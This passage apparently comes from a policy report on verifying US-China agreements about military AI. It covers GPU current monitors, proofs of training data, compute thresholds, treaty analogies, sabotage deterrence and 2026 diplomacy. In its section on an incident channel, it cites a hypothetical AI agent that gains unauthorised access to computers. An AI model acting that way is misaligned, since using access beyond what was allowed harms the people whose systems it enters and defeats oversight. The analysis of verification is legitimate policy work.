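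That method needs examples of the forbidden activity to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software only on permitted work. Again using one H200, he recorded the chip's current while it served a model or sat idle, and the software learned to raise an alarm whenever the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, even when he had tried to disguise the training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

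One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. Kimpson's model was also very small, with 168 million parameters (weights), and it ran on a single chip, whereas leading models train on thousands at once.

The approach also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip later spent idle. An inspector would notice that something was wrong. With other faults in the recordings, the monitor failed to detect training and raised no alarms. Inspectors could catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that the monitor raised an alarm.

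Besides sensors, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers monitoring a chip's memory, because training keeps changing the weights and serving does not. It rates the feasibility of this as medium, with a wait of up to three years. It presents the number format a chip uses as a less promising sign of training. Developers have trained large models at low precision, although training is sometimes assumed to need more precise arithmetic than serving.

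Inspectors could not use any of these methods to tell whether a model was military. Training on hospital records and training on intelligence reports both update weights, and a chip running the same model will probably draw about the same current whether it serves a shop or an army. Baker and colleagues call this kind of classification "too coarse-grained" to enforce a rule against one type of development while others continue. Inspectors have to examine what went into a training run to find out what it is for.

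### Checking the training data

Training data can reveal a purpose that sensors would not detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that one way to limit specialised military models might be to limit training on weapons data. But it is difficult for inspectors to know that the model was trained on the data they have seen.

An early proposal was for inspectors to repeat part of the training run. Yonadav Shavit described a version of this in 2023, building on research from 2021. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used between one copy and the next. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, rerun the training for each and check whether it produces roughly the same weights.

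Suppose a developer divides its account of a run into 1,000 stretches, and 50 of them are false. If repeating a false stretch always exposes it, inspectors who repeat 60 stretches have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. If only one stretch is false, their chance falls to 6 percent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch an account that is substantially untrue than one with a small omission.

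*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The paper adds two tools. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that starts the run's random choices, so that nobody can pick a convenient one later. The second relies on the fact that models in training briefly fit the examples they have just seen unusually well. If a saved copy of the model shows no such effect for the data the developer says it had just used, the developer's account is probably wrong. In experiments, these tools caught every form of cheating described in the earlier research, but they may not catch new ones.

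A treaty would more often need proof that a developer did *not* use weapons data. This is harder than proving use. Inspectors can prove that a record was in the training data by finding it, but if they find none, their search may have been too narrow. *Training Witnesses* (2026) claims that its method can prove either with formal guarantees. It describes earlier cryptographic proofs of training as expensive and mostly limited to very small models or simple types of network. Independent researchers have not yet tested the new method in a setting similar to a treaty.

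Baker and colleagues think inspectors could use these checks to verify a rule that covers 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because training on the last fraction takes too little compute to detect.

### Proving a fact without revealing the model

A developer would be reluctant to hand its data and weights to a foreign government, and an army would refuse. Harack and colleagues describe a way in which a developer could answer an inspector's question and keep the files secret:

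1. During training, the developer's machines turn the data, code and weights into cryptographic commitments. These are short strings of characters that fix the contents of a file without disclosing them.
2. The inspectors receive the strings, which are useless for rebuilding the model.
3. Later, the developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard. Computers there check that the files match the strings.
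4. The same computers run tests that the inspectors have supplied, and release only the result, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

A match proves that the developer has produced the same files it committed to earlier. It proves that the run used those files only if the strings came from hardware the inspectors had reason to trust. The strings might come from security features inside the AI chips, or from devices on the network connecting the chips. The inspectors can keep their tests secret too, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and because a developer who had seen the questions could prepare for them.

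Baker and colleagues sketch a similar facility with two rings of security. The inspectors would own and operate the computers. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search everyone leaving. This would let the inspectors trust the calculation while the host limited what left the building.

Part of this already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic. The participants inspected the testing code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without seeing each other's data. They relied on "confidential computing", a security feature of some of the newest AI chips. Harack thinks the same approach could be used widely today for commercial models.

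But these three organisations wanted the test to succeed, and rival governments might not. Harack himself would not bet on current chips to protect secrets from the United States or China. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and the hardware it relies on. Some chip flaws are permanent, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

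The neutral data centre and the network devices are still proposals. Harack and colleagues believe engineers could design and install suitable devices outside the chips in perhaps several months of concentrated work. They think states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on unsolved problems, such as how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent. Neither report is optimistic about verifying detailed rules on AI inside weapons, and Harack and colleagues expect such rules to remain only partly verifiable even after the five years.

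Harack also suggests that a government could use such a system to show that its civilian computers were doing civilian work. Cryptography alone would not be enough, because negotiators would first have to translate "civilian" into rules a computer can check, such as whether a file contains any record from a list of weapons data or whether a model scores above 80 percent on a test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that writing technical rules that achieve a political aim is a separate and unsolved problem.

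### Testing the finished model

Arms inspectors have sometimes classified a finished weapon with a single measurement. A detector built for the 1987 missile treaty used the neutrons given off by warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that there is no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behavior from the structure of its weights, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that experts would generally accept.

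Inspectors would have to give the model tasks and see how it performed. They would learn more about a narrow system, such as the submarine detector that the PLA requested, than about a general-purpose model. Hickey observes that a language model built for customer support could be repurposed for intelligence analysis, and one that helps doctors with diagnosis could help sort casualties on a battlefield.

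### Asking who uses it

The people who build and use a model usually know what it is for. Inspectors can identify them from contracts, accounts and access records, and can interview them to learn what nobody wrote down. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers among the simplest methods available, because neither needs new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A developer would find it difficult to keep a military purpose secret from that many people, or to ensure that none of them ever talked.

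It is unclear how well interviews with staff would work, particularly in China, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors about defence work would be taking a serious risk. Interviews may also reveal less about small projects, since a handful of trusted people can adapt an existing model and many more can then use it without knowing where it came from.

### The Llama adaptation

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted a version of Llama, a language model whose weights the American company Meta had published. They took a version with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

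A standard estimate of the compute needed for training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The six stands for the operations that each parameter needs for each token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. If the records averaged 500 tokens, the researchers used 50 million tokens in all.

| Step | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
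|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Military adaptation | 13 billion | 50 million | 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP |

The original training took about 20,000 times as much compute as the adaptation. This estimate assumes records of 500 tokens, but even if the records were four times as long and the researchers went through them five times, the original training would still have taken about 1,000 times as much.

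At the speed assumed earlier, one chip could finish the adaptation in less than three hours. An agreement that required states to declare runs above 10^25 FLOP would miss it, because that threshold is about 2.6 million times the compute the adaptation needs. Even the original training took less than a hundredth of the threshold. Negotiators could not solve this by lowering the threshold, because one of 10^18 FLOP would apply to anyone who used a single chip for an afternoon.

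More accurate accounting would not help much either. At the site with 10,000 chips, a 1 percent error over 100 days equals the computing needed for nearly 90,000 adaptations of this size.

A current sensor like Kimpson's works on runs of any size, so it might have detected the adaptation within seconds if inspectors had fitted one to the right chip. They would then have known that somebody was training a model, but they would have needed the data to learn why. The 100,000 military dialogues would have made the purpose obvious. However, the inspectors would first have needed a reason to look at a very small job, probably on a computer that no agreement about large runs would cover.

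Inspectors in China would also have found no trace of the expensive training step, because Meta had already carried it out for its own commercial reasons. Reuters learned of the adaptation from the researchers' own paper. Reading such papers can sometimes reveal a purpose that physical measurement would miss, as long as the people involved are willing to publish.

None of this proves that the adapted model was useful to the PLA. A research paper is not evidence of deployment, and 100,000 records is a small amount of data.

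### A cluster with two customers

Inspectors might have more success at a large commercial site, since they would at least know where to look. Suppose a Chinese cloud company rents out the 10,000-chip cluster for 100 days. A big online retailer uses 8,000 chips to train a general-purpose model for its shopping assistant. A defence institute uses the other 2,000 and says it is training software to plan truck maintenance.

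The earlier calculation put the maximum compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the retailer and 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the institute. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the retailer would have to declare its run but the institute would not. Inspectors would need other evidence to prioritize the institute over the retailer.

Inspectors would naturally start with the cloud company's customer records, which would show who rented which chips, for how long, and who paid. If the institute signed in its own name, the records would establish that a defence body was using the cluster, but not what the institute was using it for, since armies also need payroll systems and truck maintenance. To rule out that the retailer was working for someone else, inspectors would need to see its contracts too. But the records would reveal how much the retailer spent on AI and the timing and scale of a defence project, and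 a full customer list would expose every other company that rented from the same provider.

Next, inspectors could check the training data. Suppose the institute's files match the commitments its machines recorded during the run, and a check at the neutral data centre finds repair logs and parts catalogues but nothing on an agreed list of weapons data. That would be good evidence that the institute had told the truth about its main project. The check could still have missed a small set of weapons records, for the same reason that a threshold misses the Llama adaptation. A clean result for the retailer would show that it had not specialised its model for war, though a general model might be useful to an army without specialised data.

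If the system worked as designed, the data check would disclose only a pass or a fail, but even that could be sensitive. From a fail, Washington would learn that the institute was developing weapons software at that site, which Beijing might consider secret. The agreed list would also reveal to Beijing which kinds of military data worried Washington most, unless the inspectors kept part of it hidden.

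Tests of the finished models could mislead inspectors the most. The retailer's model, trained with four times as much compute as the institute's, might do well at summarising intelligence reports or finding flaws in software. The institute's model might be good only at predicting when a gearbox will fail. Inspectors who judged by ability alone would then classify the retailer's shopping assistant as the military system. A rival government could also use the test scores to estimate how advanced Chinese developers' models were, unless the neutral data centre reported only whether each model was above or below an agreed level.

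The three checks are more useful together than separately. Inspectors can use the records to decide which customer to look at, the data to check whether that customer's account is broadly true, and the tests to find abilities that the account does not explain. If the truck-maintenance software were excellent at recognising warships, for example, the inspectors would have a strong case for asking more questions.

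Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something ambiguous should first ask for an explanation, then investigate that point, and demand more intrusive access only if doubts remain. At this cluster, inspectors would concentrate on the institute and leave the retailer's model alone unless its contracts or data gave a reason to examine it. After 100 days they might be fairly confident that the institute had trained maintenance software on its 2,000 chips. They would still not know whether the retailer would later license its model to the PLA, or whether the institute had other computers elsewhere.

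## Which agreements would work without a clear civilian-military line

Inspectors at the shared cluster had to find out what each customer's model was for because they were looking for military work. They could have skipped that question under a rule that applied equally to the retailer and the defence institute. Other rules would ignore training and restrict how armies use AI. But some of these alternatives require access to defence sites, and others leave dangerous projects unrestricted.

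### Five designs compared

| Design | What inspectors must tell apart | What they must see | Effect of military-civil fusion (MCF) | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on military training only | Military runs from civilian ones | Data, contracts and users, at civilian and military sites | Severe: one firm may do both kinds of work | Civilian models that an army adopts; strategic projects under civilian control |
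| Inspection of declared civilian sites, with military sites exempt | Civilian sites from military ones | Chips and workloads at civilian sites, and whatever leaves them | Severe: work can move to an exempt site | Everything at exempt sites |
| Limit on every run above a given size | Large runs from small ones | Every site with enough chips, including defence sites | Moderate: purpose is irrelevant, but more sites hold defence secrets | Small runs, fine-tuning and the use of existing models |
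| Ban on particular uses | The forbidden use from similar permitted ones | Weapons software and command procedures | Slight | All training and every other use |
| Advance notice of large runs, without a cap | Announced large runs from unannounced ones | Much the same sites as for a limit on every run | Moderate, for the same reason | Any run that a state announces |

An army could obey a limit on training military AI models and lose very little. Suppose military training runs may not exceed 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a commercial model with a hundred times that much compute, and a PLA contractor fine-tunes it on intelligence reports. Nobody has broken the rule, and the PLA has a better model than it could legally have trained itself. The American armed forces could do the same. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum that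 directs national-security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions.

Inspectors would still have to examine civilian runs, because a state that wanted to cheat would disguise a large military run as a commercial one. They would need to establish the purpose of every large run in the country, including those at firms that sell to both the PLA and the public. Even then, they would have no authority over a strategic project, meaning a state-backed bid for decisive advantage, if a civilian body ran it for civilian purposes.

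### Why a military exemption is the weak point

A government might find it easier to admit inspectors only to the data centres it declares civilian. If runs at those sites were capped at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors could enforce the cap by measuring the runs, without asking what any model was for. But the cap would apply only at sites the government had declared civilian.

A company could begin a permitted training run at an inspected site, then copy the weights and training data to a PLA site exempt from inspection and continue well past the limit there. Inspectors would see only a run that stopped early, as many do when results are poor. Under MCF, the company's engineers might already share a laboratory with PLA researchers, so their visits to the exempt site would not look suspicious.

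A state could also put a strategic project on a military base from the start, even if a civilian ministry paid for it and civilian scientists ran it. The exemption would then protect the kind of project a rival had most reason to fear, and inspectors who asked about it would be exceeding their authority.

Any army with its own data centres, including America's, could exploit the exemption in these ways. MCF makes this easier because China already has joint laboratories, shared zones and officials whose job is to bring companies and the PLA together. Moving a project might require a new contract but not a new kind of organisation.

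Negotiators could try to make the exemption safe by limiting the number of AI chips at exempt sites. At the speed assumed for the shared cluster, one chip can do about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. An exemption for 10,000 chips would therefore allow

10,000 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

a year, more than twelve times the civilian limit. To keep all the exempt sites together below 10^25 FLOP a year, the parties would have to allow them only about 800 chips. Neither army would be likely to accept that, since both want AI for intelligence, logistics and much else. A larger quota would be easier to agree on but would leave room for a forbidden run.

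### What nuclear safeguards track

Nuclear safeguards deal with a similar danger. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. Inspectors look for diversion, the movement of something permitted for civilian use into a forbidden use. They compare what a plant should contain with what they find:

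missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Some discrepancy is normal because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA judges how serious a discrepancy is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

The same accounting could work for chips. Suppose a group of data centres starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000. Inspectors expect to find 115,000 but count 108,000. The missing 7,000 chips could do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a run above the civilian limit. Inspectors would have good reason to ask where the chips were, without needing to know who was using them.

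Nuclear inspectors can detect diversion by checking whether material is missing from a plant's accounts. This method does not work for AI models, because a company can copy a model to a military site and keep the original, so nothing would be missing from its accounts.

Chips also keep no trace of their past work, whereas inspectors can sample uranium and measure its enrichment.

AI also has no stable equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and changes slowly, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as developers find better methods. Daley distinguishes this problem from outright cheating because a training run could comply with the limit and still produce the ability that negotiators meant to prevent.

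Even nuclear safeguards exempt some military uses. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fueling a submarine's reactor. The state has to keep the agency informed of how much it has withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines has made this provision controversial. A similar provision would be of little use for AI, because a military could keep a copy of any model it returned to civilian use.

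The treaty also recognises China and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to open their military programmes, so neither government has accepted nuclear safeguards as a comprehensive check on the boundary between its own civilian and military work.

### How the chemical treaty tests purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has no general exemption for military sites. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, an army may hold small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could not credibly claim to need 50 tonnes for that.

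Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, and also to make mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes more than one tonne a year must declare it, and a plant that makes more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection. The convention limits each state to one tonne in total of the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes sarin. A member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host may use managed access to shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure remains largely theoretical.

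The quantity of a chemical is good evidence of whether it is meant for military use, because an attack usually needs far more of a poison than a laboratory does. With AI, the civilian project may use more compute than the military one. Meta used about 20,000 times as much compute to train Llama commercially as PLA-linked researchers are estimated to have used to adapt it for military purposes. A test based on quantity would have flagged Meta and missed those researchers.

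The convention's test of type is more promising. For specialised systems, a list of sensitive training data could serve the same purpose as the convention's lists of sensitive compounds, but it would do little about general-purpose models.

### Does a limit on all runs avoid the problem?

Under a universal limit on training runs, no one would need to determine whether a run was civilian or military. It would not matter whether DeepSeek belonged on the Pentagon's list or whether a ministry's research project was secretly for the PLA. Moving a run to a military base would not avoid the limit, which would apply there too.

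But inspectors would have to check that no defence site was conducting a forbidden run. Ford (2025), in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*, doubts that governments would let anyone inspect the most important parts of their military software. He argues that revealing a model's weights would be like giving the weapon to the inspector, and that details of its training data could help an enemy corrupt later versions. He also says he has no idea how to verify a treaty on weaponised AI while the private sector is racing to develop commercial AI.

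Ford's objections are weaker against a limit based only on size. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a site had and whether the chips were working together on a large training run, but they would not need to read the weights or know what the data contained. This information could still reveal the scale and timing of defence work, so the limit would reduce the secrecy problem without removing it.

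The number of defence sites inspectors must enter depends on the limit, as these figures show. They use the speed assumed earlier and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Limit on a single run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | about 1.2 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 7,900 | about 12 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 79,000 | about 120 megawatts |

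Many ordinary military bases use more than a megawatt, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would make many of them suspect. Far fewer could supply 120 megawatts to AI chips, and inspectors could probably rule out most of those by examining their power lines and cooling equipment. A high limit therefore makes access easier to negotiate, but it also allows more capable models.

The parties would need a safety margin because a state could train for longer than a year or link several smaller sites. Faster chips would also change the figures. Negotiators can still bargain over the number of sites, the sensors and the limit, but they have much less room to bargain over the purpose of training, which may be undecided when it begins. If both governments were willing to restrain AI development, a universal limit would be easier to verify than a limit on military training.

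Securing that willingness is the larger obstacle. A universal limit would stop companies from building models they expected to sell and require both governments to give up a possible lead. Trump said in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A government with that view has little reason to accept a cap while it is ahead.

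### Asking only for notice

Under an advance-notice agreement, a state could announce the date and amount of compute for a large training run without giving the run's purpose, so Beijing would not have to say whether it was for the PLA.

Daley sketches how the two countries might run such a system. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The parties would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by increasing inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

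Checking that nobody had hidden a run would still require information about defence sites. But a state would have less to gain from hiding a run than it would under a cap, because it could lawfully conduct the same run after announcing it. Announcing the run would sacrifice only surprise, though a state hoping for a decisive lead could still be tempted to hide the run to preserve it.

Monitors would also need signals of an unannounced training run while it was under way. If they discovered the run only after its developer had copied the finished model, the other government would learn of the breach but get no advance warning. Both sides would need a quick way to resolve doubts.

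An agreement between two countries would also miss runs in other countries unless it covered companies' activities abroad or the host countries joined. Chinese firms can rent computing power in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice in November 2026.

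Requiring advance notice of large training runs would not stop a strategic project. Washington might learn that a Chinese laboratory was about to start the largest training run in history and have no right to object, though it could prepare its defences or begin a larger run of its own. Notice might therefore reduce panic about hidden projects but speed up competition over those that are announced.

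### Banning a use

Military-civil fusion would hardly affect a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, because the ban would apply whether a private company, a university or a state-owned arms company had written the software. Both governments have a selfish reason to comply, because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

The boundary between deciding and advising is difficult to draw. An AI system might classify warning data as an attack under way and recommend a launch, leaving an officer two minutes to approve it. The officer would formally make the decision, but might have no realistic way to check the recommendation. A ban that required only a human signature would allow this arrangement.

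Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. In his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he proposes dividing nuclear operations into separate deployment and decision-making steps and identifying the risks in each. The Chinese and U.S. governments could then look for red lines that both accept. For example, an agreement might allow AI to translate an intercepted message but forbid it to transmit a launch order.

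Verification would be extremely intrusive, since inspectors would have to study the software and procedures that control nuclear weapons. Governments would probably rely on promises instead. Promises may be tolerable for a ban that both sides want to keep, but they offer little reassurance about uses of AI where a state could gain by cheating.

Hickey suggests limits on particular weapon platforms, such as aircraft or missiles, as another way to reduce the risks of military AI. Such limits could be easier to check because inspectors can count equipment. But they would not restrict AI models, including ones that plan operations or find weaknesses in enemy networks.

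### Threatening to disable a rival's project

If states cannot verify any agreement, they might still restrain one another through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this fallback "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under the AI version, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

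The sabotage could begin with spies tampering with a model or its chips, then escalate to cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres or power stations. Hendrycks and his co-authors think major powers already have the means and motive to do much of this. They want governments to make the threat explicit so that nobody assumes a rival consents because it has not yet acted.

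The threat requires a distinction that may be harder to draw than the one between military and civilian sites. A rival has to tell a strategic project from an ordinary commercial run. Suppose Washington sees a large new training cluster in China. If attacking costs the same whatever the cluster is for, an attack appears worthwhile when

p × s × L > C.

Here p is the probability that the cluster hosts a strategic project, s is the chance that sabotage would stop the project, L is the loss Washington expects if the project succeeds, and C is the loss it expects from the sabotage, including likely retaliation. If L is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.5, Washington would sabotage the cluster once it thought p was above 40 percent.

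Suppose Washington puts the probability at 20 percent, then raises it to 50 percent after learning that the company shares a laboratory with the PLA. By this calculation it should now attack, even if the laboratory has nothing to do with the cluster and the company is only training a shopping assistant. The numbers are invented to illustrate how MCF could turn weak evidence about an organisation into a reason for sabotage.

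Poor information would also weaken the deterrent, which works only if restraint makes a state noticeably safer. If Beijing believed that commercial and strategic projects were equally likely to be attacked, it would gain no safety by giving up the strategic one and might as well pursue the project with the larger reward.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that a rival might mistakenly attack a data centre that was only serving consumers. They recommend greater openness and suggest that AI inspectors might eventually check a project and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. The fallback is needed because verification is lacking, but it would then require some of that same verification.

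Several critics think the threat would be unreliable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see one another's progress clearly, agree on where the red lines were, or be confident that sabotage would succeed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government could miss a real breakthrough or see one where none existed, and that either mistake could be dangerous.

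In a 2025 commentary for RAND, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before its rival had attacked anyone, and doing so might itself start a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives are worse. That may be true if neither side will accept monitoring, but the argument does not help a government decide which data centre to attack.

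Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the power of a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Ford also notes that this could sound like a compelling case for an arms race. A state that believed the comparison might hide and protect its project instead of abandoning it.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Official talks have stayed close to the least intrusive designs. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed technological risks and global governance. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement that covered one use of AI and included no inspections.

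In the Tsinghua report, Sun proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and later extending it to other strategic weapons. But he advises against rushing into substantive military talks, because neither government is likely to accept much transparency about such weapons soon. His caution fits the later negotiations, which have mostly concerned accidents and general principles.

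Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry presumably meant the first under the trade mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva.

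After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the wording, said it respected the American term. The published terms included no limit on training and no inspections.

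The incident channel is only slightly like advance notice of a training run, because a government would use it after something had already gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

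A warning channel based on harm would not need to separate civilian from military AI. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, the victims would need a warning whether the agent came from a retailer or the PLA. A government might still delay the warning to protect secrets if the accident began at a defence laboratory. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

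The September announcements included a promise of another exchange by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes him as hoping to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Comparing methods could help testers agree on what counts as a dangerous ability without either side having to give the other access to its models.

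Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or how the two countries would apply them.

Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human. An attack could meet the second requirement but not the first. If a general orders an attack and autonomous drones then choose their own targets, a human has started the operation but has not taken part in each decision to fire.

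The public Chinese account of Xi's position is broader. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said AI must always remain under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not show that Beijing accepts either version of the military rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

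If both leaders meant what Bessent described, they have extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. This would be a significant political change, but compliance with the broader principle would be harder to verify. Nuclear launch is a rare decision with a small chain of command, whereas armies make thousands of decisions during an ordinary operation.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that the two countries might not be able to agree on much more than its modest results. He said cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. The November promise of guardrails may show that he was too pessimistic, but the two governments have yet to publish any terms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

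## How Beijing describes foreign inquiries into its companies

An agreement that sent inspectors into Chinese companies would need more from Beijing than the general principles of November 2026. Chinese officials already have standard objections to foreign governments investigating those companies. A treaty could answer the objections about who is investigating, but the objections about what foreigners would learn would also apply to treaty inspectors.

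### The reaction to the 1260H list

On 8 June 2026, the day the Pentagon published its updated 1260H list, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of drawing up discriminatory lists. According to CBS News, the embassy added that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries where they do business.

Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave nearly the same answer the next day. He objected that Washington 泛化 (*fanhua*, "generalises") national security and 打压 (*daya*, "suppresses") Chinese companies without reason. The Chinese text appears in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a trade office in Shenzhen.

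In a sharper statement, which Xinhua's *China opposes US listing certain Chinese firms as 'military companies'* (2026) dates to 13 June, the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing state power and ignoring what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing. It demanded that the Pentagon revoke the listings and threatened countermeasures. On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, and the finance ministry barred government purchases of products from 46.

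Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), an analysis with translations of the official texts, had put the chance of retaliation at about 30 percent. Beijing protested when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025, but took no visible action. The 2026 measures were largely symbolic, because most of the targets sold little or nothing to the Chinese government and the procurement ban exempts goods that American-owned companies make in China.

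In their June statements on the American list, China's foreign and commerce ministries dispute its fairness. They do not mention military-civil fusion (MCF) or discuss whether any particular company works for the PLA, leaving the companies to address the facts.

### What the companies denied

Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless". BYD said it was "not a military enterprise". Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", repeating a sentence it had used in November 2025 after Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon wanted to list it (Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as 'no basis'* (2025)).

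Alibaba's statement rules out less than it seems to. Military-civil fusion is a national strategy with its own commissions, zones and funds. A company could stay out of all of them and still sell cloud computing to a PLA institute on ordinary commercial terms. The statement would also remain true if a military contractor downloaded one of Alibaba's published models.

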